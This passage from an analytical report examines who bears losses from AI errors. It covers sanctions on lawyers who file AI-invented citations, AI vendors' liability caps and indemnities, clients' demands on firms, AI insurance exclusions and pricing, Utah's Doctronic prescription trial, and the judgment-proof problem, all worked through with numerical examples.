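A delay in finding cases may explain part of the fall. The quarterly figures imply that about 940 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026, but the database held only 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). So about a quarter of the older decisions were added later, and similar late additions could raise the third quarter's total above the second's. American lawyers show no clear improvement either, as the database gained about 37 entries a month involving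 them up to late July and about 42 a month from then until mid-October.

Even if the fall is real, sanctions may not have caused it. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. He also doesn't think there are many such cases, all things considered, and the legal software company Clio puts the number at about 955 out of roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023. That comparison understates the risk of using AI, since most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI-drafted brief.

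The mistakes are also becoming harder to spot. Elrod notes that the problem now often appears as a false quotation from a real case, or a real case that doesn't say what the brief claims. A free tool can show in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a real case to see whether it supports the argument. So the same count of 376 could leave out more bad briefs now than it would have in 2023.

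### Would bigger fines work?

A calculation with invented figures shows when a $3,000 fine is too small to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that reading every case cited in a brief takes $300 of a lawyer's time. Suppose also that one AI-drafted brief in 20 contains a false citation and that someone notices half of them, so a lawyer who doesn't check is caught on 2.5% of her briefs. Checking then pays for itself only if being caught costs her at least $12,000. A 27% chance of a $3,000 fine has an expected cost of $810, so the damage to her career would have to cost her at least $11,190. If better AI cuts false citations to one brief in 200, being caught would have to cost at least $120,000 for checking to pay for itself.

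But suppose that just confirming that each case exists takes $10 of her time and would catch most of the false citations. At the original error rate, this is worth doing if trouble costs more than a few hundred dollars, which it nearly always does. So a lawyer who files an invented case probably hasn't weighed the fine against the effort and chosen to risk it. Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools can be wrong. Larger fines might still help by attracting attention, and Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" one. But the $5,000 fine in *Mata* attracted worldwide attention, and the mistakes continued.

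Judges also punish dishonesty at least as much as the failure to check. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had taken responsibility, and the Ninth Circuit said much the same about an early apology. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Leniency towards lawyers who admit fault encourages honest answers once a judge asks questions. It does less to make anyone check beforehand, because a lawyer who plans to apologise can expect a lighter sanction.

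Making lawyers pay their opponents' costs may be more effective. Bloomberg Law reports that the biggest awards now come when opponents ask to recover the cost of exposing fake citations. An Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay a combined $59,500. An opponent who expects to recover her fees has a reason to check every citation in the other side's brief. That raises the chance of getting caught, and in the calculation above, doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

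### Consultants and auditors

A consultant's report, unlike a court filing, has no opponent looking for mistakes in it. In 2025 the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a $440,000 report that contained references invented by AI, as Chen (2026) mentions in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*. References are as easy to look up as court cases, but no judge had the power to fine the person who wrote the report or refer them for discipline. A refund also can't exceed the price of the report, however much damage a government does by relying on it. One refund doesn't show how often consultants check AI output, and a client who finds a mistake may prefer to settle it quietly.

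Auditors are closer to lawyers than to consultants. In the United Kingdom, the partner in charge of an audit signs the report by name. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, treats AI as a tool, so the firm and that partner remain responsible for the audit. Its 2025 review of the six largest firms found that they generally weren't measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

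The council also inspects samples of audit files, including files from audits in which nothing went wrong. An inspector can therefore ask how the team checked an AI output that turned out to be right, whereas a court looks at how a lawyer checked a citation only after someone has found it to be false. In their review, Lerner and Tetlock favour holding people accountable for the process, as an inspector can, rather than for the result. An inspector who reads only the file may still reward the team that wrote the best note about its checking, so she would need to repeat some of the checks herself.

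## How do contracts move losses between vendors, firms and clients?

Deloitte's refund for the faulty Australian report couldn't exceed what the government had paid for it. Companies that sell AI to businesses put a similar limit in their contracts. These contracts also settle who must check the output and who pays if a third party sues.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses and not consumers, disclaim any warranty that its outputs are accurate or complete. A warranty is a contractual promise about a product, so without one a wrong answer isn't in itself a breach of contract. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that their output will be accurate.

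Anthropic and OpenAI both make their customers responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic's customers acknowledge that factual claims in outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy", and they must warn their own users of this. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), clinicians who use its health care product should always verify the information and never rely mainly on it for a decision about a patient. If a firm sues a vendor over an error that a check would have caught, the vendor can reply that the firm had agreed to check. An injured client could use the same clause to argue that the firm knew it shouldn't rely on the tool without checking it.

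A liability cap limits how much the vendor can owe a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both set the cap at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both exclude most claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. Anthropic's cap covers claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, as far as the law allows. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The caps also limit what customers can owe the vendor.

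Anthropic and OpenAI each indemnify their business customers against claims that an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. In return, Anthropic's customers indemnify it against claims over their inputs or over uses that break certain rules. OpenAI's customers promise more, because their indemnity extends to claims related to "Customer Content", which includes outputs. Neither company's liability cap applies to these indemnities. If a patient sued OpenAI over a wrong answer that a hospital had acted on, OpenAI could argue that the hospital must pay the full cost of the claim.

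### A $2 million loss

Suppose a firm pays $20,000 a year for an AI tool, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and a wrong answer causes a loss of $2,000,000. The table shows who bears the loss, ignoring insurance and legal costs and assuming everyone can pay what they owe.

| What happens | Vendor | Firm | Client or outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm compensates its client in full and recovers the cap from the vendor | $20,000 | $1,980,000 | $0 |
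| Firm compensates its client in full, but the vendor has broken no promise | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Firm's own contract limits its liability to $500,000, and it recovers the cap | $20,000 | $480,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Outsider wins the full loss from the vendor | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Outsider wins the full loss from the vendor, and the firm must indemnify it | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

The first row is optimistic for the firm because the firm has to show that the vendor broke a promise, although the vendor never promised accuracy, and that the loss was not indirect. Both companies also send most disputes to arbitration, and a firm could easily spend more than $20,000 on lawyers to recover $20,000.

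Even in the first row, the vendor bears only 1% of the loss, so its incentives are close to those under operator liability in the economic models. If better testing cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm per customer but reduce the vendor's expected payments by only $100. The vendor might still do the testing to keep its customers, if they can tell that it makes the product safer.

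This kind of cap depends on the fee, which may have little to do with how much harm an error could cause. A clinic that spends $500 a year asking about drug doses could recover at most $500, while an advertising agency that spends $200,000 on slogans could recover up to $200,000.

Vendors have a serious reason to want caps, though. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’* that an AI failure may affect many customers at once. If one fault cost 500 firms $2 million each, the vendor would owe at most $10 million with the cap and could owe $1 billion without it.

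### How common are these terms?

The broadest count comes from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack compares TermScout's figures for AI vendors with those for subscription software.

| Term | AI contracts | Subscription software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
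| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Mack calls the AI contracts a sampling from various vendors but doesn't say how many there were, so the smaller differences may mean nothing. Liability caps are not specific to AI. The larger differences are in the promises about how the product will perform, and these promises matter more when a customer uses software for judgement instead of storage.

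According to TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*, most subscription software contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Loring and Sevener (2025), in *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze*, write that AI vendors often limit damages to monthly fees, but they give no figure for how often.

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The documents consistently made users responsible for whether the output was correct, but differed over who indemnifies whom. Replit, for example, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of its platform. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six chatbots as they stood in November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying users.

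These two studies cover published standard terms. A bank or large hospital chain can negotiate better terms in a private contract, so the findings apply more to small practices.

### Why vendors cover copyright but not wrong answers

A vendor that won't promise an accurate answer may still pay to defend a customer against a claim that the answer infringes copyright. One reason is that the vendor chooses the training data and builds the filters that stop a model from reproducing protected text, and customers can inspect neither. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends much more on the customer, who chooses the task and decides whether to check the answer.

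Vendors control much of a model's accuracy as well as its training data, so control alone can't explain why they cover copyright claims more readily than losses from wrong answers. Copyright claims are also easier to pool, because claims against different customers often raise the same questions about the same training data. The vendor can prepare one defence, and it may have to defend its use of the data anyway. Losses from wrong answers vary far more between customers. The same mistake about a drug dose could lose a student one mark and cost a hospital $1,000,000, although both paid a few cents for the answer. A vendor that covered both at one price would attract the riskiest users and give them less reason to check the answers.

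Vendors also wanted to win business customers who worried about copyright. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic followed Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, Google and others in offering protection against copyright claims near the end of 2023. Google Cloud covers customers automatically if they follow responsible AI practices. But the terms of IPsoft, a smaller company, exclude infringement claims over outputs, and users of free versions generally aren't covered either. Competition for customers can't explain why vendors seldom cover wrong answers, because a hospital would probably value that even more than copyright protection.

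The copyright indemnities also have conditions. OpenAI's doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features. This resembles De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule, under which the vendor pays only if the operator checked. OpenAI's condition should be easier to enforce, since a vendor can probably tell from its own records whether a filter was on, but not whether a lawyer read a case.

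OpenAI's indemnity also excludes output that the customer has modified. On a literal reading, a lawyer who corrects an AI draft, as she should, could lose her protection against copyright claims. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification.

### What clients demand from firms

A law firm or consultancy that buys AI is also a supplier to clients who have their own rules about its use. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* reports that some companies don't want their outside lawyers to use AI at all, while others want them to use it to cut costs. Guidance from IARDC, the Illinois lawyers' regulator, notes that a client may also have to pass on restrictions that bind it, such as public procurement rules.

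Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) covers more than 1,500 professionals in law, tax, risk and government. About two-thirds of the corporate respondents thought their outside firms should use AI, but fewer than 20% required it. Forty percent of professionals had some clients who told them to use AI and others who told them not to.

Demands for disclosure are more common. KPMG (2026) found that 82% of general counsel, the chief lawyers of companies, expect law firms to explain clearly how they use AI. But in a 2025 survey described in ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap*, 59% of in-house lawyers didn't know whether their outside firms were using generative AI on their matters. Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Law Survey Finds AI Disclosure Gaps* (2026) reports that four in ten law firm respondents said their firms don't disclose lawyers' AI use on bills, though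 some may disclose it elsewhere.

A contractual ban can limit how often a firm uses AI, which negligence law seldom does. But a client can't enforce the ban if it can't tell whether AI drafted a document. A lawyer who breaks the ban also has a reason not to record how she checked the draft and not to ask a colleague to review it. Requiring disclosure instead of banning AI avoids that problem, but ACC Docket advises companies to push for lower fees where AI saves time, and a firm that expects this has a reason not to disclose its AI use.

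Firms can also limit what they owe their clients, though professional rules restrict some firms. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit her malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making the agreement. A company with its own legal department can therefore accept a cap more easily than a tenant facing eviction. US courts usually refuse to enforce a patient's waiver of the right to sue for negligent treatment. In the United Kingdom, a business can't use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

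Consultants and software developers have more freedom. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes a way to divide the risk. The firm that delivers AI-made work would answer for testing it and meeting the specification, and the client would answer for the data it supplied and how it used the result. A developer would pay for a security flaw in code it delivered, but not for one that appeared after the client changed the code without retesting it. The contract's general liability cap would apply to ordinary defects, with higher caps for risks such as data protection. The firm wouldn't pay if the client skipped a review it had agreed to do.

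The firm may still owe its client $500,000 for an error while its AI vendor owes it only $20,000. Pinsent Masons warns that suppliers may try to close this gap by passing the model developer's disclaimers on to their own customers, and advises banks and insurers to ask what terms their suppliers have accepted. If every company in the chain passes the disclaimers on, the last client bears the loss, though it probably knows the least about the model.

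### The dispute over hospital agents

Contract clauses that make customers check each output work poorly for AI agents, which take a series of actions with little supervision. In October 2026 Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described a "standoff" between many health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Tanner's article, the two sides disagree over who will control these agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private health information. Anderson named no hospital or company, and the article includes no reply from the AI companies.

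OpenAI's published terms for its agents, which it calls dots, state that "You are responsible for actions they take". They also require the user to provide oversight appropriate to the task, including reviewing what the agent does. Treude finds that coding tools' terms likewise treat an agent's actions as the customer's own use of the tool, however independently the agent acted. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, reviewing each for one minute would take nearly 17 hours, or the full working day of two people. A hospital that reviews only a sample risks a dispute after an accident over whether the sample was big enough.

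The hospital decides which records an AI agent can open, while the AI company has more influence over whether the agent stays within those limits. Morgan Lewis's approach suggests a compromise in which the hospital pays for harm the agent does within its permissions, and the AI company pays if the agent bypasses them. A log of the agent's actions could often settle which happened, but it would help less if the hospital had set the permissions carelessly and the agent had also misbehaved.

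Anderson sees signs that some companies will accept part of the liability. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association wants the contracts changed, and its October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

### Does the law matter if the parties can bargain?

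The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain at no cost, they will agree on the precautions worth taking, whoever the law makes liable. For example, the law firm that drafts contracts with AI skipped a $600 check when it bore 20% of the harm, because the check would have saved it only $320, though it would also have saved its client $1,280. If the client pays the firm an extra $400 to do the check, the firm gains $120 and the client gains $880.

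The firm with the $20,000 tool could make a similar deal with its vendor. If testing costs the vendor $5,000 per customer and prevents $10,000 of expected harm, the firm would gain $9,900 from the testing and could pay the vendor to do it. The firm may also prefer a cheap tool with a low cap to an expensive one with a high cap, especially if it can catch errors more cheaply than the vendor can prevent them.

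The parties to these deals often lack the information they need. The client has to know that AI drafted the contract and confirm that somebody checked it, but most of the in-house lawyers in the 2025 survey didn't know whether their firms used AI. The firm can't see how much testing its vendor does. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) argues that both sides also need reasonable access to information about the terms other companies accept. TermScout says the benchmarks for AI clauses are still taking shape.

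Unequal bargaining power is a weaker objection on its own. A dominant vendor could do the testing, charge $7,000 more for the tool and make a profit, as long as customers understood what they were buying. Its power would mostly affect who keeps the gain. In practice, though, one set of standard terms covers thousands of customers, and negotiating separately may cost more than a $20,000 contract is worth. The terms can also change later. Anthropic, for example, can update its terms on 30 days' notice.

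Bargaining over liability fails most clearly when the person harmed has no part in the contract. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and says the software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge let him sue Workday itself, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Loring and Sevener treat the case as a warning to vendors that rely on their contracts for protection. Workday's contracts with employers can't take away an applicant's right to sue, although an indemnity in those contracts could make an employer reimburse Workday.

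The parties to a contract also have little reason to bargain over harm that neither expects to pay for. In the example of Mr. Park, who lost his foot to sepsis, the hospital and the vendor together expected to pay $41,000 of a $1,000,000 injury, and the nurse another $500. Even a perfect bargain between the hospital and the vendor would leave out most of his loss. If the hospital agreed to indemnify the vendor, it would take on the vendor's $5,000, and Mr. Park would still bear the remaining $958,500.

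## Does insurance make AI users more careful?

A hospital or law firm that is liable for an AI error may pay little of the cost itself if it has insurance. The insurer charges a premium and covers losses up to a limit, usually after the firm has paid a first portion called the deductible. Insurance protects injured people when the firm couldn't otherwise pay them, but it also gives the firm less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

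Insurers can use the terms of a policy to restore some of the user's reason to check AI output. Suppose a law firm is liable for all of the harm from an AI-drafted contract and can spend $600 to check it, which cuts the expected harm from $2,000 to $400. If each mistake costs a client $1,000,000, an unchecked draft has a 1 in 500 chance of a mistake and a checked one has a 1 in 2,500 chance.

| Insurance | What the firm saves by checking | Does it check? |
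| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1,600 | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | No |
| Fixed premium, $50,000 deductible | $80 | No |
| Fixed premium, $400,000 deductible | $640 | Yes |
| Premium matches the risk of each draft | $1,600 | Yes |
| Full cover, but only for checked drafts | $2,000 | Yes |

Deductibles work badly here because the mistakes are rare and expensive. The firm checks only if the deductible is above $375,000, which a small firm may be unable to pay. If each mistake cost $10,000 and mistakes were 100 times as common, any deductible above $3,750 would be enough. The last two arrangements avoid this problem, but the insurer has to find out whether the firm checked by inspecting its work or investigating after a claim. The last one can also encourage wasteful checks, since the firm would pay up to $2,000 for a check that prevents $1,600 of harm.

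### Why a doctor's record barely affects her premium

An insurer can also charge more after a claim, which works like a deductible paid in instalments. Malpractice insurers price mainly by specialty and area, and do little of this. The Doctors Company's *Utah Highlights* lists a discount of at most 12.5% for eligible doctors with no claims. If a doctor with a $20,000 premium lost that whole discount for three years after a claim, she would lose $7,500, or about 2% of the average radiology malpractice payment of $344,197. In the economic models, bearing 2% of a loss prompts almost no checking. Other insurers may add surcharges or refuse to renew a policy, and a lawsuit still takes up a doctor's time and causes distress.

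Insurers ignore most of a doctor's claims record because claims against any one doctor are rare and many don't involve negligence, so a much higher premium after a single claim would often punish bad luck. Hospitals treat more patients, so their records are more informative. An AI system used on a million patients could produce enough claims for an insurer to judge it on its own record.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

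Many business insurance policies don't mention AI. If such a policy covers a mistake, it may also cover the same mistake made with AI. Insurers call this silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. The estimate comes from a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance.

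In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. Each removes coverage for certain harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Form | Policy | Harm no longer covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
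| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes all three exclusions. CG 40 48, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". A chatbot that recommends a wrong dose clearly fits this definition. VitalSign, the sepsis tool, is a harder case because it produces a risk score and an alert. An insurer could call the alert a response, and the hospital could argue that the exclusion was never meant for predictive tools.

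These forms matter less to doctors and lawyers than to many other businesses, because professionals usually insure their mistakes under a separate professional policy. Exclusions like the one from the insurer W. R. Berkley are a bigger threat to them. Its "absolute" exclusion for specialty policies applies to AI use "by any person or entity". Read literally, it could leave a lawyer without cover for a mistake in a document her client drafted with AI, even if she never used AI herself.

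It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study by the research organisation RAND that found no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms, and concluded that most of the market's policies still did not mention AI. Professional policies may be changing faster. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that found professional liability insurers moving during 2025 from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions.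 Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were still spreading.

When a policy excludes AI errors, the firm bears the whole loss from them, so a firm that can afford to pay has a strong reason to check its AI output. A firm that can't may carry on uninsured. But if the policy still covers mistakes in unaided work, the firm can protect itself more simply by no longer using AI. Similarly, the law firm with the $800 labour saving gave up checked AI because it was liable only for AI errors. An exclusion can have this effect even where the law treats both kinds of mistake equally. It also gives a firm that keeps using AI a reason to hide this from its insurer.

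### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits show

The RAND study, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, also examined public databases of generative AI incidents and lawsuits. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of the 713 incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Neither kind of case looks much like a doctor or lawyer relying on a wrong answer. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) concludes that businesses using AI barely appear in the data yet.

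Vendors have faced most of the lawsuits in this database, but operators may have more losses than it shows. Private settlements rarely reach public databases, and patients and insurers often can't tell that AI was involved. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers aren't set up to track AI claims, which end up under labels such as cyber or product liability. However, underwriters of lawyers' professional policies do report AI-related claims, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026).

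Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report with a different count, of over 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. Patent and copyright claims made up only 23% of them, and the report concluded that operators of other companies' AI tools carried most of the risk. Testudo, which helped produce the report, sells insurance to those operators and so benefits from that conclusion. But the two databases evidently count different kinds of lawsuit, and RAND's isn't necessarily the more complete. Neither gives the number of claims per firm using AI, which is what an insurer most needs.

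### Why AI is hard to price

Suppose an insurer covers 300 firms for a year and none has a loss. If each firm had a 1% chance of a $1,000,000 loss, there would still be about a 5% chance of a year with no losses, so the insurer can't be confident that a fair premium is below $10,000. More years of data would normally help, but the firms may have moved to a different model by then. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the AIUC-led report, says that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon relate to systems that few people still use.

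Shared models are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in a year is below 1 in 500. But if all the firms use the same model and a single fault causes every loss, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer holding $20 million couldn't pay the $1 billion.

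Real portfolios fall between these extremes, since firms use a shared model for different tasks and some of them catch its errors. Even so, Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this concentration the clearest new insurability problem that AI creates. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. That would protect insurers but leave operators paying for the faults they can do least to prevent, especially as the vendor's contract usually caps what they can recover.

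Insurers also have to consider who buys AI cover. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, over 90% of businesses surveyed thought they needed cover for AI risks, and interest was higher among heavy AI users and firms that had already had a serious incident. If an insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them the same price. Careful firms may then find the policy too expensive and drop it, which raises the average risk of the firms that remain insured.

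### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers are specialising. Munich Re, for example, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, while Armilla focuses on hallucinations and wider AI liability. The comparison relied largely on public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so some of this cover may prove narrower than described when a firm makes a claim.

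The limits are modest for a large company. Armilla offers up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million if the AI system passes an audit. A $50 million limit would easily cover the loss of Mr. Park's foot, but not a fault that injured 100 patients as badly.

Insurers' conditions vary as much as their limits. CSIS describes Munich Re evaluating an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring it, and underwriters at Beazley asking about AI governance before they offer cover. Testudo promised policies without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent. Its policy covers injury and financial loss from AI errors, but at launch Testudo wouldn't insure vendors or firms that customise the underlying models. Skipping audits makes a policy easier to sell, but it also makes it harder for the insurer to reward firms that check their AI.

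Insurers can also ask applicants how they check AI output. In Zorz (2026), *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the insurance lawyer David Halbreich says underwriters now request records of bias tests and human review procedures, and that an insurer can later treat the answers as promises and use them to deny a claim. This gives a firm that says a person reviews every output a strong reason to make sure someone does, but it gives firms an equally strong reason to promise less on the form. If the insurer refuses to pay, the injured client may also go uncompensated.

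### Doctronic in Utah

Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance for its AI prescription renewals, began its Utah trial in January 2026 under a 12-month agreement with the state. The AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, but it can't write new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

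Fortune (2026) reported a plan for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, after which the AI would work alone and the company would sample 10% of cases. A test of 250 renewals could easily miss rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 contained none. The rollout has been more cautious than planned. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, because a doctor could stop its mistakes.

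Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter in April objecting to the trial (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state continued the trial, and by October other companies were running pilots and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had agreed to take part (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

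Once the AI works alone, Doctronic will be both vendor and operator, so no doctor will share the loss. An insurer could then base the premium on the system's own record, which is much harder to do for a single doctor. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello says that courts haven't yet decided whether a company like Doctronic is as responsible for a mistake as the doctor who would normally sign the prescription. If Doctronic owes patients less than a doctor would, its insurance will pay them less. The company also has no medical licence to lose, so the pressure to be careful has to come from the premium and the state's power to change the trial, rather than from the fear of discipline that a doctor has.

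### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have made other technologies safer. CSIS points out that fire insurers founded the association that writes much of America's fire code, and that car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced how cars are built. Trout and colleagues hope insurers will do something similar for AI by setting standards, testing systems and charging less for safer ones. Their report's co-authors come from AIUC, which would profit from such a market, but also from universities, other insurers and AI companies.

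Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record on making customers more careful is mixed. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That growth is a good reason to expect AI insurance to grow too, but it doesn't show that insurance makes customers safer. CSIS credits cyber insurers with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, yet it also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. An insurer can influence security without verifying it, for example by making thousands of companies answer the same questionnaire, even if it can't tell which of them answered honestly.

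Insurers can inspect a building's sprinklers more easily than a lawyer's review of an AI-written draft, because the sprinklers stay in place, while the review lasts a few minutes and leaves only the record she makes of it. Trout and colleagues suggest using tests of an AI system's performance to set premiums, which would help insurers assess the AI's accuracy but not the lawyer's diligence. An insurer could also require firms to plant errors in some drafts, then base the premium on how many their employees catch.

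Insurers can also help by sharing what they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues say the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists pooled data from malpractice claims and used it to improve their practices, helped to reduce deaths sharply. This approach doesn't depend on making each doctor pay more for her own mistakes, but applying it to AI requires insurers to know which claims involved AI, and most don't yet.

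Even a well-informed insurer would want to prevent only the losses it pays for. The nurse and the hospital together expected to pay $36,500 of Mr. Park's $1,000,000 injury. The $5 manual screen prevents $10 of expected harm per patient but would save their insurer only about 37 cents, so the insurer would have no financial reason to require it.

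## Does liability push risky AI use towards people who cannot be held to account?

A company has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for before going bankrupt. This suggests an argument against stricter liability for AI errors. If large hospitals and law firms give up the riskiest uses of AI because they would have to pay for the mistakes, people with fewer assets to lose may take over those uses and be less careful.

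Some people and companies are hard to hold to account because they can't pay for the harm they cause, like a start-up with $50,000 in the bank. Others have money, but nobody can sue or discipline them, perhaps because they are anonymous, live abroad or have a contract that protects them. Both groups face too little liability, so they have less reason than others to turn down risky work. Other people face too much liability because they take the blame for decisions they didn't control. For example, a nurse can be held liable for relying on an AI alert when her hospital told her to, which gives her a reason to avoid AI.

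### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, a company that cares only about average gains and losses chooses the amount of care that minimises

cost of care + chance of an accident × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

A company with $1 million of assets therefore takes as much care to avoid a $10 million accident as it would to avoid a $1 million one.

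Suppose an AI service has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Human review of its output costs $30,000 a year and halves that chance. The review prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows which companies would do it.

| Company's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | No review | No review |
| $4 million | No review | Review |
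| $10 million | Review | Review |

Under strict liability, the review saves a company half a percent of its assets, so it pays for itself only if the company has at least $6 million. Under negligence, a company that reviews owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. The review then saves it 1% of its assets, so $3 million is enough. Shavell finds that, in general, negligence leads companies to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, provided that courts can tell who took it.

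A company with few assets may also offer a service that nobody should offer. Suppose a service earns $40,000 a year before the costs of review and liability, but causes $50,000 a year of expected harm even with review, so it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, a company with $10 million would lose money on the service, so it won't offer it. A company with $1 million expects to pay only $10,000 a year in damages, so it makes $30,000 a year by offering the service without review.

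Strict liability has not made the smaller company behave any worse here, since that company would have skipped the review even without liability. Liability has also stopped the larger company from offering a harmful service. It would backfire only if the larger company's customers moved to the smaller one and the larger company had been more careful to begin with, for example to protect its reputation.

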